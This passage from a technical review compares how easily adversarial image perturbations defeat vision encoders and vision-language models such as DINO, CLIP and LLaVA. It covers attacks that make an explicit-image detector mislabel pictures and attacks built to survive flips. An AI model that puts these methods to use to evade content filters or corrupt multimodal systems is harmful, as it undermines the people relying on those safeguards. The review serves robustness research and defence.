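The pattern resembles the one for DINOv2. On each set of questions, the attack made for that set does the most damage, and the encoder attack does more than any attack made for a different task. On captions, the encoder attack does more damage than even the attack made for captions. That result depends on the choice of APGD, because a stronger attack through the whole model lowers the caption score to 3.1. On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in pictures, this stronger attack leaves 0.0% of the answers correct and the encoder attack leaves 10.1%. The encoder attack removes the picture's information, but the model can still answer some questions without it. An attack through the whole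 model can make even those answers wrong. The encoder attack is faster, taking about 8 hours for the full set of COCO captions, compared with 42 for an attack through the whole model.

Adding the language model's internal vectors to the encoder attack's loss hardly helped. The CIDEr score went from 7.1 to 7.3 on COCO and from 6.3 to 5.4 on Flickr30k, a second caption dataset, and the run took almost four times as long.

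One reason may lie in how LLaVA connects its two parts. Unlike a small linear head, which ignores most directions in feature space, LLaVA's connecting layer expands each token from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, so it has room to keep every direction. If $\Delta z$ is the shift in the patch tokens and $W$ the layer's weight matrix, then

$$\|\Delta z\,W\| \ge \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta z\|$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the matrix's smallest singular value, the least it can stretch any vector. *VEAttack* puts it at about 0.597 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so at least 60% of any shift gets through. The argument has two gaps. LLaVA-1.5 has a second layer after this one, with a nonlinear step between them, so the bound covers only part of the connection. The language model may also ignore some of the shifts that do reach it.

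*VEAttack* attributes the smaller drop on questions to the language model's attention. Image tokens received an average attention value of 0.10 during captioning and 0.08 during question answering, while the tokens of the user's instruction received 0.35 and 0.47. This fits the idea that answers depend more on the question's wording, but the difference for image tokens is small. Some answers are also easy to guess, which would produce a smaller drop even if attention were identical.

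On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, LLaVA's F1 score fell from 84.5 to 42.8. *VEAttack* takes this as a sign of more hallucination, meaning that the model reports objects that aren't there. The F1 score alone can't establish that. It combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects that the model finds. If half of the objects are present and a model ignores the picture and answers "yes" with probability $p$, its expected F1 score is about

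$$F_1 = \frac{p}{p+0.5}$$

A blind model that answers "yes" with probability $p = 0.37$ would also score 42.8. Because it mostly answers "no", it would overlook more objects than it invents.

Displacing features is much easier than moving them towards a chosen target. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) describes a targeted attack on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba. The attack first spent 500 steps pulling the encoder's features for 200 COCO photographs towards a chosen concept, with a budget of 16/255. The loss stayed above the researchers' threshold for success on 153 photographs. For the other 47, a second stage of 500 steps also optimised the attack through the language model, and the target word then appeared in 38 captions. The count of 153 depends on the threshold, and Qwen's encoder differs from the ones above. Even so, the first stage failed on most photographs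 with a budget four times that of the untargeted attack on LLaVA.

### Chest X-rays

Nearly all of these results are for everyday photographs. *Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, 2026) tested four encoders on chest X-rays. I-JEPA learned from ordinary photographs, while the other three, CheXWorld, X-WIN and RadJEPA, apply the same approach to medical images. X-WIN's original weights are not public, so the researchers trained their own version on a smaller dataset.

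They kept the encoders frozen and trained a small head for each on 78,468 X-rays with labels for 14 findings. The score is AUROC, the probability that the head ranks a random X-ray with a given finding above a random one without it, averaged over the 14 findings. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the scores for 1,000 test images at the strongest setting of each change.

| Change to the image | CheXWorld | X-WIN | RadJEPA | I-JEPA |
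|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| **Black-box attacks** | | | | |
| SPSA | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| **Ordinary corruptions** | | | | |
| Noise | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Higher brightness | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Higher contrast | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

SPSA is a representation-level attack that doesn't use gradients. It tries small random changes, checks which ones move the output embedding further from the original, and builds up a harmful direction from these trials. The Boundary Attack starts from a large random change that already alters the prediction and shrinks it as long as the prediction stays altered.

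The two attacks barely affected the three medical encoders, while extra brightness and contrast hurt them most. I-JEPA showed the opposite pattern. Its score fell by 0.12 under the Boundary Attack, which Mansur and colleagues report as a loss of 18%. The score had been 0.15 above chance, so the attack removed 80% of I-JEPA's advantage over guessing.

These results are weak evidence of how well the medical encoders would withstand a serious attack. The Boundary Attack starts from a random change and had only 80 queries to shrink it, so the final images may still resemble noisy ones, and I-JEPA scores almost the same under noise as under this attack. SPSA had a budget of 0.20, or 51/255 if brightness runs from 0 to 1 as usual. This is more than six times the limit in most studies of photographs, yet SPSA had no measurable effect on the medical encoders. Either these encoders are unusually secure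 or SPSA failed to find the harmful directions. A white-box attack would settle which, but Mansur and colleagues left such attacks out because they consider query access more realistic in a hospital.

The heads were also weak before any attack. On clean images, I-JEPA's head in the attack tests scored 0.65, while a plain linear classifier the researchers trained on I-JEPA's features scored 0.75. With clean scores this close to 0.5 and only 1,000 test images, differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance. RadJEPA's score rose slightly under noise, which Mansur and colleagues attribute to the small sample.

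Here too, a larger shift in the embedding did not always mean more damage to the task. When brightness and contrast were changed, the similarity of CheXWorld and X-WIN embeddings to the clean ones was often lowest, at about 0.4, at what Mansur and colleagues call the mildest setting. That label is misleading because the mildest brightness setting multiplies every pixel by 0.3, which removes 70% of the light, while the strongest multiplies it by 2.2. The low similarity at the mildest setting is therefore unsurprising, but the AUROC was lowest at the bright end, where the embeddings had moved less.

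### Attacks that a flip can undo

In all of these studies, the attacked image goes to the encoder as a digital file, without being printed and photographed again. Pulfer and colleagues add that their attack does not withstand resizing or flipping, which they argue limits its real-world impact.

Belousov and colleagues found that mirroring an attacked image can undo most of the damage. On the Oxford photographs, PGD against the features of DINOv2 ViT-S lowered the mAP for easy queries to 0.5. Mirroring the attacked images from left to right raised it to 82.0, close to the 85.5 for clean mirrored images. A website that mirrors or resizes uploads for unrelated reasons might therefore stop such an attack.

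Mirroring the image fails to protect against an attacker who prepares for it. SIA includes flips and resizing among the random transformations in its search. After SIA, the same mirroring raised the mAP only from 0.6 to 4.0, again with a budget of 3/255. The fragility that Pulfer and colleagues describe thus comes from how plain PGD searches for its changes, and the encoder remains vulnerable to attacks that survive a flip.

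## Among models trained on images alone, does the training method matter?

The training method affects how much accuracy an image-only encoder keeps under very weak attacks, but nobody has found a rule that predicts which methods do better. Under attacks of ordinary strength, nearly all of these encoders fail. Most of the evidence comes from attacks through a classification head, and only a few comparisons use attacks that displace the features directly.

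### DINO against supervised training

*Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (Rando, Naimi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether training without labels makes a vision transformer harder to attack. It compares two ViT-B/16 models, one trained with DINO and one with supervised training, which uses images with class labels. The three attacks, all through the classification head, are PGD, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner. FGSM takes a single step that uses the whole budget. C&W has no fixed budget and searches for a small change that alters the model's answer. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, with budgets on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

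| Attack | DINO | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 80.2 |
| FGSM, 0.001 | 58.9 | 55.1 |
| PGD, 0.001 | 56.8 | 47.7 |
| FGSM, 0.03 | 1.8 | 17.3 |
| PGD, 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| C&W | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Rando and colleagues conclude that DINO and the supervised model do not differ significantly, but the results look more like two differences in opposite directions. At the small budget, DINO keeps nine percentage points more accuracy under PGD, too large a gap to be chance even with 3,000 test images. At the large budget, the supervised model does much better under FGSM, but PGD brings both models below 1%. The supervised model's lead therefore shows only that FGSM, which takes a single step, was a poor attack on it.

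The small budget is about a quarter of one brightness step out of 255, so saving the attacked image as an ordinary file would round every value back to the original. The attack could still work if the system accepts unrounded values, or if it shrinks a larger image first, because averaging neighbouring pixels can produce fractional changes. Several comparisons below use the same budget.

### Why contrastive training could be worse

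*Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) argues that the contrastive loss itself makes a model easier to attack. The argument starts from two properties that Wang and Isola described in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020). SimCLR's loss pulls the vectors for two views of the same image together ("alignment") and pushes the vectors for different images apart. These vectors have length one, so they lie on a sphere, and pushing them all apart spreads them evenly over its surface ("uniformity").

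SimCLR trains without labels, so it pushes two photographs of cats apart like any other pair. Gupta and colleagues call such pairs false negatives. If a dataset has ten equally common classes, about one pair in ten is a false negative. Pushing these pairs apart spreads out the images of a class until some of them lie right beside another class.

In the simple case of two dimensions, the sphere is a circle, and ten classes that share it equally each get an arc of 36 degrees. Supervised training can gather all the images of a class near the middle of its arc, which is 18 degrees from either boundary. If the images instead spread evenly along the arc, their average distance from the nearest boundary is 9 degrees, and a tenth of them are within 1.8 degrees of one. An attacker who can turn the features by 1.8 degrees could change the label of that tenth, but couldn't change the label of any image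 gathered near the middle.

Gupta and colleagues extend this to more dimensions by dividing the sphere's surface area among classes and among images, then treating the areas as distances. For CIFAR-10, the area per class is 5,000 times the area per image, because each class has 5,000 training images. When they measured distances, the average between images of different classes was only 1.19 times the average within a class for SimCLR, compared with 1.98 times for supervised contrastive training. The derivation is therefore no use for predicting the size of these ratios, though the measured difference between the two methods is in the direction they expected.

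The argument has two other gaps. First, it concerns only the margin, but an attack's success also depends on how far it can move the features, which can't be inferred from an even spread. Second, SimCLR applies its loss to the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which users normally discard. A linear probe receives the features from before that network, and these may not be spread in the same way.

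### Testing the argument

The best-controlled evidence comes from CIFAR images. Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models with three different losses for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). They kept the rest of the training nearly identical and averaged the results of five runs. One of the losses, SupCon, uses the labels to pull images of the same class together instead of pushing them apart. The table gives accuracy before and after AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, with a budget of 1/255.

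| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, ordinary loss | 95.4 → 18.6 | 74.9 → 13.6 |
| Labels, contrastive loss (SupCon) | 95.5 → 24.3 | 76.3 → 11.9 |
| No labels, contrastive loss (SimCLR) | 92.7 → 13.7 | 68.9 → 8.7 |

SimCLR did worst on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. SupCon, a contrastive loss that uses labels, beat ordinary supervised training on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, so neither is reliably better.

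Gupta and colleagues then changed SimCLR so that it stopped repelling images whose features were very similar to those of the current one. The similarity threshold began at 0.99, when the features were still poor, and fell to 0.7 during training. Accuracy under the same attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, about half the way to SupCon's. This is the best reason to think that false negatives do some of the harm, because the experiment removed many of them and left most of the training unchanged. But the improvement is limited to weak attacks. With PGD at 8/255, both the supervised model and the unmodified SimCLR model scored 0.0%.

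On ImageNet, Gupta and colleagues had to use published models, which differ in more than the loss. At the quarter-step budget, AutoAttack left a supervised ResNet-50 with 16.2% accuracy, SimCLR with 4.4%, SwAV with 10.8% and BYOL with 17.3%. BYOL trains a student to predict a teacher's features, without pushing the features of different images apart. SwAV has no contrastive loss either, but it sorts images into clusters of equal size, which also spreads the features out, so Gupta and colleagues group it with the more vulnerable methods. Among ViT-B models, the contrastive MoCoV3 kept 27.9% accuracy, the supervised model 47.0% and DINO 51.5%.

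The choice of supervised baseline matters more than these comparisons suggest. Under PGD at nearly the same budget, DINO's ViT-B kept 58.0% in this study and 56.8% in the study by Rando and colleagues, so the two attacks were about equally strong. But the supervised ViT-B kept 59.6% in this study and 47.7% in theirs, because the two studies used different supervised models with the same architecture. As a result, DINO looked about as robust as the supervised model in this study and more robust in theirs.

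### Eight encoders and 34 attacks

A broader comparison, *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self Supervised Learning in Vision*, finds no clear split in robustness between contrastive and non-contrastive methods. It tests seven self-supervised ResNet-50 models and one supervised one, all with 23.5 million encoder weights and trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images. Besides the methods above, the seven include Barlow Twins and VICReg, which avoid giving every image the same output by making the features uncorrelated.

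*Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, by Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, contains the individual results. It lists 34 attack settings for ImageNet, of which 18 compute a new change for each image and 16 apply the same pattern to every image. The table shows the average relative drop in each task's score, in per cent, with the encoder frozen. "Transfer" is classification on nine smaller datasets, segmentation is on PascalVOC, and detection means finding people in photographs. Segmentation and detection have their own sets of attacks.

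| Training | ImageNet | Transfer | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 (contrastive) | 46 | 51 | 74 | 79 |
| BYOL | 48 | 55 | 75 | 80 |
| VICReg | 48 | 54 | 74 | 84 |
| Barlow Twins | 49 | 54 | 73 | 75 |
| SimCLR (contrastive) | 53 | 57 | 74 | 85 |
| DINO | 55 | 57 | 76 | 75 |
| Supervised | 55 | 60 | 78 | 79 |
| SwAV | 57 | 60 | 75 | 76 |

On ImageNet, one contrastive method has the smallest drop and the other is in the lower half. DINO, which should benefit from having no repelling term, only ties with the supervised model, and SwAV does worse. The paper's summary that self-supervised models are consistently more robust than supervised ones on ImageNet is therefore too strong. SimCLR's drop is smaller partly because its accuracy started lower. It ended with an average accuracy of 32.1%, below the supervised model's 34.5%.

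These results agree closely with those of Gupta and colleagues where both studies ran the same test, although the paper presents the two as contradictory. Under FGSM at the quarter-step budget, both found 24.3% for SimCLR and 39.4% for BYOL, and their figures for the DINO and MoCoV3 versions of ViT-B matched to two decimal places. The conclusions differ mainly because the later study adds ResNet versions of MoCoV3 and DINO, as well as universal attacks. Across the per-image attacks alone, the supervised model dropped by an average of 59%, less than SimCLR (61%) and SwAV (63%), as Gupta and colleagues would expect. Under universal attacks, SimCLR dropped by 44%, less than SwAV and the supervised model, which both dropped by 50%.

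Frozen encoders that lost more accuracy under attack on ImageNet also lost more on the nine smaller classification datasets, with a correlation of 0.94. If the user fine-tunes the encoder, the correlation remains at 0.93 for universal attacks but falls to 0.36 for per-image attacks. The training method would therefore be a poor guide to how well a fine-tuned system resists per-image attacks.

In segmentation, all eight encoders dropped by nearly the same amount. The paper suggests this is because the attacks mainly target the segmentation head, a multi-layer network called DeepLabV3+. Another reason is that the average includes attacks that are too strong or too weak to separate good encoders from bad ones. On PascalVOC, where clean scores were 74 to 78, two of the seven attacks, ALMA and DAG, left every encoder with a score below 1, while a third, ASMA, left every encoder with at least 69.

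The small remaining differences don't repeat across datasets. The supervised encoder had the largest drop on PascalVOC (78%) but the smallest on Cityscapes street scenes (74%). In detection, its drop was in the middle for finding people but the largest on COCO, at 67%, compared with 50% for Barlow Twins.

### What the averages hide

An average drop of 46% might suggest that MoCoV3 usually gives the right answer about half as often under attack as before. In fact, its accuracy is close to normal under some attacks and close to zero under others, as the individual results for ImageNet show (accuracy in per cent):

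| Attack | MoCoV3 | BYOL | SimCLR | DINO | SwAV | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 74.6 | 68.9 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 76.1 |
| One pixel | 72.6 | 72.5 | 66.5 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| PGD, 0.25/255 | 42.4 | 39.6 | 26.6 | 25.7 | 26.5 | 35.3 |
| PGD, 1/255 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C&W | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SSP (universal) | 48.6 | 41.1 | 35.1 | 38.6 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
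| FG-UAP (universal) | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

Under PGD, the encoders differ by up to 17 points at the quarter-step budget. At 1/255, an eighth of the usual 8/255, all eight score 1.5% or below. The success rate of C&W is a less useful comparison because the attack has no fixed budget, and the size of the change it needs would be more informative. Adding more weak attacks to the study, such as changing one pixel, would raise every encoder's average without making any of them more secure.

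The quarter-step figures also depend on how well the researchers tuned the attack. PGD with 20 iterations reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 26.6%, while FGSM, which uses only one, reduced it to 24.3%. An effective iterative attack should lower accuracy at least as much as a single iteration within the same budget. Gupta and colleagues' version of PGD, also at a quarter step, reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 10.9%.

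Most of the per-image attacks go through the classification head, but several universal ones work on the features. SSP (self-supervised perturbation) optimizes a pattern to distort a network's internal features, without using labels. This makes it close to a representation-level attack, and the training method appears to matter a lot against it, since MoCoV3 kept 48.6% and the supervised encoder 9.4%. FG-UAP, which also uses no labels, targets the features of the final layers. It left none of the eight encoders with more than 4.3%, so MoCoV3's advantage did not hold against it.

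A result on CIFAR-10 seems to contradict the claim that self-supervised encoders do better. Under FGSM at the quarter-step budget, the supervised encoder kept the most accuracy (42.8%), followed by SimCLR (37.9%), while DINO kept 27.6% and SwAV 19.4%. At four times that budget, the supervised encoder did worst (29.7%) and SimCLR did best (59.9%).

Under the single-step attack, all seven self-supervised encoders kept more accuracy at the larger budget than at the smaller one. The larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does, so an effective attack should do at least as much damage with it. The single large step must have overshot the harmful changes. PGD found them and left every encoder with at most 0.03% accuracy at the larger budget, so neither single-step ranking is good evidence about security.

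The paper uses single-step attacks to test whether the accuracy loss comes from the encoder or the head. It divides the average shift in the head's outputs by the average shift in the features, and on ImageNet this ratio is 17.4 for SwAV and 3.0 for the supervised encoder. But raw distances depend on the scale of the features, so the higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that SwAV's head amplifies disturbances more. A second ratio avoids this problem by comparing changes in direction. Together, the two ratios explained 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss for frozen encoders, but each analysis included only eight encoders.

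### Architecture and the three versions of MoCo

DINO and MoCoV3 also have published transformer versions, one about the size of ResNet-50 and one ViT-B. Their average drops on ImageNet, in per cent, were:

| Training | ResNet-50 | Smaller transformer | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 55 | 46 | 42 |
| MoCoV3 | 46 | 61 | 51 |

MoCoV3 does better than DINO as a ResNet and worse as a transformer, so a ranking of training methods on one architecture may not hold on another. This helps explain why DINO looked good in the early studies of transformers.

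MoCoV3's decline as a transformer comes mostly from the universal attacks. Its average drop under per-image attacks was 54% for both ResNet-50 and ViT-B, but its drop under universal attacks rose from 36% for ResNet-50 to 47% for ViT-B. Other researchers had designed some of these attacks for convolutional networks, so Çağatan and colleagues had to adapt them, and some adaptations look doubtful. ASV left the ResNets with 62% to 69% accuracy but every transformer with exactly 0.10%, the accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Another attack, FFF, hardly affected the ViT-B versions of DINO and MoCoV3. The comparison between architectures therefore partly measures how well the attacks were adapted to transformers. The evidence for DINO's improvement is stronger because its drop under per-image attacks also shrank, from 64% as a ResNet to 45% as a ViT-B.

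The three versions of MoCo are more evidence that the contrastive loss alone doesn't determine the outcome. All use essentially the same loss and the same ResNet-50, yet the average drop was 71% for the first version, 52% for the second and 46% for the third. The second version added a multi-layer projection head and stronger random changes to the training images. The third removed the queue of earlier examples and added a prediction head, another small network used only in training.

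Çağatan and colleagues credit the projection head with most of the second version's gain over the first, but that version also added image changes, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Their tests of BYOL suggest that the image changes may have contributed. BYOL's average drop was 48% with the full set of random changes and 55% without colour distortion, though those two models may also differ in other training settings.

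They also suggest that it helps to keep a moving-average copy of the network (momentum), like DINO's teacher. But all three versions of MoCo do this, including the one with the 71% drop. Longer training made little difference. MoCoV3's drop was 48% after 100 epochs and 46% after 1,000.

### When the attack displaces the features

Pulfer and colleagues used their representation-level attack to compare training methods on four ViT-B encoders. All attacks had a distortion of 40 dB. The table shows percentage accuracy on Imagenette.

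| Encoder | Clean | Attacked | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| DINO | 85.0 | 5.4 | 6 |
| MAE | 71.5 | 6.2 | 9 |
| MSN | 85.8 | 9.9 | 12 |

Pulfer and colleagues trained the heads on all of ImageNet. If the heads choose among its 1,000 classes, random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time, so an accuracy of 9.9% would mean that MSN and MAE keep some information about the image, although too little for any application. Guessing would reach about 10% only if the heads chose among Imagenette's ten classes.

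DINOv2 has the best clean score and the worst score under attack. Its much larger training set could explain this as easily as its loss. Studies also disagree on whether DINOv2 is less robust than DINO. In the head-based tests by Çağatan and colleagues, PGD at 1/255 left DINO's ViT-B with 8.6% accuracy on ImageNet and DINOv2's with 0.8%. But in the STL10 tests by Kowalczuk and colleagues, DINOv2's ViT-B kept more accuracy than DINO's.

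For contrastive models, the evidence from attacks on features is also mixed. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) proposes a defence and compares it with a baseline for 11 training methods, using attacks such as AdvEncoder. The baseline's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 47% for SimCLR and 37% to 45% for two versions of MoCo, but only 12% for BYOL and 10% for DINO, no better than guessing among ten classes. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Gupta and colleagues' argument. SupCon, which trains with labels and so should produce compact classes, also kept just 16%. But contrastive methods aren't always more robust, since NNCLR, a contrastive method that takes its matching pairs from different images, scored 11%.

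### Feature dimension and linear probes

Feature dimension, which Pulfer and colleagues blame for the weakness of small models, can't explain the differences in the last table, because all four ViT-B encoders output 768 numbers per token. A comparison between sizes in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* also counts against dimension as a general explanation. With the paper's defence in place, the smallest of three DINOv2 encoders detected faulty parts best, and its lead grew under attack. The paper suggests that larger encoders amplify a small image change as it passes through more layers. The result comes from a defended system and a different task, so it doesn't show that small encoders are generally safer.

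Pulfer and colleagues also found that, for the MAE and I-JEPA families, displacing the features did significantly less damage than attacking through the head. For DINOv2, displacing the features did more damage in classification. One possible reason for the difference is that a linear head can use more of the information in some models' features than in others'. MAE learns to reconstruct pixels, so its features have to preserve colour, texture and position as well as what is in the picture. An attack on the features may therefore use much of its perturbation budget to change information that a linear classification head doesn't use, which an attack through the head would avoid.

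MAE's low clean accuracy of 71.5% fits this explanation, but the attack results at ViT-B size do not. MAE kept 5.9% accuracy after the attack through the head and 6.2% after the attack on its features. MSN had a larger gap, with 5.1% after the attack through the head and 9.9% after the attack on its features, even though a linear probe works much better on MSN's features. Whatever weakens the attack on the MAE family must therefore appear mainly in its larger encoders or in segmentation. A poor linear probe could also help the attacker, because low clean accuracy suggests that margins are small and a smaller shift can change the prediction.

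The attacks through the head left DINOv2, MAE and MSN with 4.4%, 5.9% and 5.1% accuracy, a much narrower range than the 0.2% to 9.9% left by the attacks on features. At this size, the three encoders are therefore about equally vulnerable to an attacker who knows the head, and they differ mainly in how much of the feature displacement affects classification. I-JEPA is harder to judge because Pulfer and colleagues tested it only in the huge and giant sizes. Its result could come from predicting features instead of pixels, from the size of the networks, or from an attack that used too few steps (50 small ones) for networks that large.

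## Is CLIP easier to attack than DINO?

CLIP, DINO and DINOv2 all fail almost completely at the attack budgets most studies use, so their scores under attack reveal little about which is easier to attack. The DINO models do better in some tests where the attacker's task is harder, but the published encoders differ in too many ways to attribute this to one cause.

### What a fair comparison needs

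To find out whether CLIP's training makes it easier to attack, a researcher would need two encoders that differ only in their training method. They would have the same architecture, size, input resolution, training images and type of head, and the researcher would attack both with the same budget and an equally strong attack. The public versions don't allow this:

| | CLIP | DINOv2 | Possible to match? |
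|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ViT, ResNet or ConvNeXt | ViT | Yes, by choosing ViTs |
| Size | Mostly base, large and huge | Small, base, large and giant | Yes, at base and large size |
| Patch size | 16 or 32 pixels at base size, 14 at large size | 14 pixels | Only at large size |
| Input resolution | Often 224 pixels | Adjustable | Yes |
| Training data | 400 million to 5 billion images with captions | 142 million curated images | No |
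| Head | Usually text vectors | Usually a trained linear layer | Yes, with the same head on both |
| Budget and attack | Researcher's choice | Researcher's choice | Yes, though equal steps may not mean equal strength |

The main obstacle to comparing CLIP with DINO is that they were trained on different data as well as with different losses, so even a perfectly run attack on both encoders can't separate the effect of the data from that of the loss.

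### A test where every score is near zero

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a fair comparison of CLIP and DINO. It uses encoders to judge how similar two pictures look. In the NIGHTS test, the encoder receives a reference picture and two candidates, and should pick the candidate that people find more similar to the reference. It picks the one whose class token has the higher cosine similarity with the reference's, so the test requires neither text for CLIP nor a trained head for DINO.

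All the encoders ran at 224 pixels, and the attack used 100 steps of APGD at 4/255 on the reference picture. The attacker knew both candidates and pushed the encoder towards the wrong one. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder | Training images | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2 billion, with captions | 85.1 | 0.0 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 1.2 million | 90.2 | 1.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 142 million | 85.7 | 0.0 |

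DINO's 1.1% is a very small lead. The lead grew slightly after light fine-tuning on NIGHTS. CLIP ViT-B/16 and DINO then had the same clean accuracy, 94.5%, but under attack CLIP's accuracy fell to 0.0% and DINO's to 3.6%. Two fine-tuned CLIP models with 32-pixel patches scored 1.8% and 0.1% under attack, so the gap among CLIP models is about as large as the gap between the best of them and DINO.

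These scores show a ceiling effect: the attack succeeds on nearly every image, so it can't do noticeably better on one encoder than on another. Suppose that $\epsilon_i$ is the smallest budget at which an attacker can change the answer for image $i$. For $n$ images that the encoder gets right without an attack, the accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is

$$A(\epsilon) = \frac{\text{number of images with } \epsilon_i > \epsilon}{n}$$

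Two encoders can both score 0% at 4/255 even if one needs a change several times as large as the other. This would happen if one encoder's images all failed between 0.2/255 and 1/255, and the other's between 1/255 and 3/255. Measuring $A(\epsilon)$ at smaller budgets, where it is still falling, would reveal the difference. Croce and colleagues varied the budget, but only for models built to resist attacks.

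Existing results suggest that, for attacks through a classification head, such a sweep should concentrate on budgets below one brightness step. Croce and colleagues found that CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.1% to 0.0% at a budget of two steps (2/255). In the head-based tests described earlier, DINO's ViT-B kept most of its accuracy at a quarter of a step but little at one step, and DINOv2's kept almost none at one step. A difference that appears only below one step would matter little in practice, since saving the image as an ordinary file usually erases such small changes.

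Attacks on the features alone may make the models easier to compare. When Pulfer and colleagues varied the distortion in their attack on the SigLIP encoder inside PaliGemma, the caption score fell steeply but not straight to zero. This shows how much distortion makes SigLIP fail, but DINOv2 has no equivalent caption score, so we can't tell from this result whether SigLIP fails at a lower distortion than DINOv2.

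Croce and colleagues also displaced features directly in a retrieval test on landmark photographs, at 4/255. On the medium-difficulty Oxford queries, CLIP ViT-B/16 fell from 47.2 to 1.0 and DINO from 36.6 to 1.0. On the Paris queries, CLIP fell from 74.3 to 2.8 and DINO from 63.5 to 4.8. Part of the remaining scores may be due to chance, because a random ranking's expected score is roughly the share of the collection that is correct.

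### How far the same attack moves the features

Cosine similarity can fall further than accuracy, because its minimum is −1. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, report it for several undefended encoders, as a baseline for a defence that adds learned tokens to the input. Their attack takes 30 PGD steps and changes each colour value by at most 8/255, with a distortion limit of 40 dB. The table gives the average similarity between clean and attacked features, and lower values mean a more successful attack.

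| Size | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with registers | OpenCLIP | DeiT-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.09 | 0.01 | | |
| Base | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Large | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.13 | |
| Huge | | | 0.10 | |
| Giant | 0.12 | 0.08 | | |

OpenCLIP is a collection of openly trained CLIP models, and DeiT-III is a vision transformer trained on class labels. Registers are extra tokens that Meta added to some versions of DINOv2 to remove artefacts from its attention maps.

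Neither family's features are consistently easier to move. The attack moved OpenCLIP's features further at base size and DINOv2's further at large size, with a 0.07 difference in similarity each time. Adding registers to DINOv2 changed the similarity by 0.02 to 0.08, so this small design change can matter about as much as the choice between families.

The averages are not fully comparable, because those for OpenCLIP and DeiT-III come from the last 800 images used to train the defence, while those for DINOv2 come from a separate evaluation on ImageNet. The similarities were also computed without subtracting the mean feature, which might explain DeiT-III's 0.16 if its features share a large common component.

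CLIP and DINOv2 may fail in a similar way. Large transformers contain a few internal values far greater than the rest, called massive activations, and setting these to zero harms performance. In the ViT-L versions of OpenCLIP and DINOv2, the attack made the massive activations much smaller, while in DeiT-III it made the largest one somewhat larger. *Robustness Tokens* cites this as a sign that attacks exploit massive activations, but it measured only one image per model, and the attack works just as well on small encoders, which lack them.

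### When the attacker has to reach a target

A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one, so encoders can differ more in how well they resist it. Croce and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a detector of sexually explicit images. The detector compares a picture's features with those of 1,500 labelled pictures and copies the label of the closest one. The attacker doesn't know these pictures but has 16 others from the target class, and uses 200 steps to move the picture's features towards theirs, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives the percentage of pictures labelled correctly before and after the attack.

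| Attack | CLIP ViT-B/16 | DINO ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe pictures towards "explicit" | 89.6 → 0.0 | 79.0 → 4.8 |
| Explicit pictures towards "safe" | 92.6 → 4.0 | 86.8 → 12.7 |

DINO kept more correct labels in both directions, even though its accuracy started lower. In a similar test with pictures of guns, DINO's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 20.5%, and a CLIP model's fell from 99.1% to 9.9%. That comparison is less fair because the CLIP model was a ConvNeXt and the pictures came from ImageNet, which DINO was trained on.

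DINO's advantage might come mostly from how it arranges safe pictures, rather than from how far an attacker can move its features. If CLIP groups safe pictures closely together, moving a picture towards 16 of them will also bring it close to the labelled safe ones. If DINO scatters them, the same movement may leave the picture near ones with a different label. DINO's lower accuracy on clean safe pictures fits this explanation. These tests don't include DINOv2.

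The best evidence that DINOv2 is harder to attack than CLIP is the study of AI-generated image detectors by Musso and colleagues. With the same kind of head on both encoders, displacing the features fooled the CLIP detector nearly twice as often as the DINOv2 detector. But even when the attacker had full knowledge of the head, the attack on DINOv2 succeeded on only 62% of the images. That rate is surprisingly low for an undefended model at 8/255, because attacks of similar or smaller size reduce DINOv2's accuracy on object categories to almost zero. Either a real-or-fake head leaves unusually large margins on DINOv2 features, or the attack was too weak for this encoder.

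### Training data and resistance to image changes

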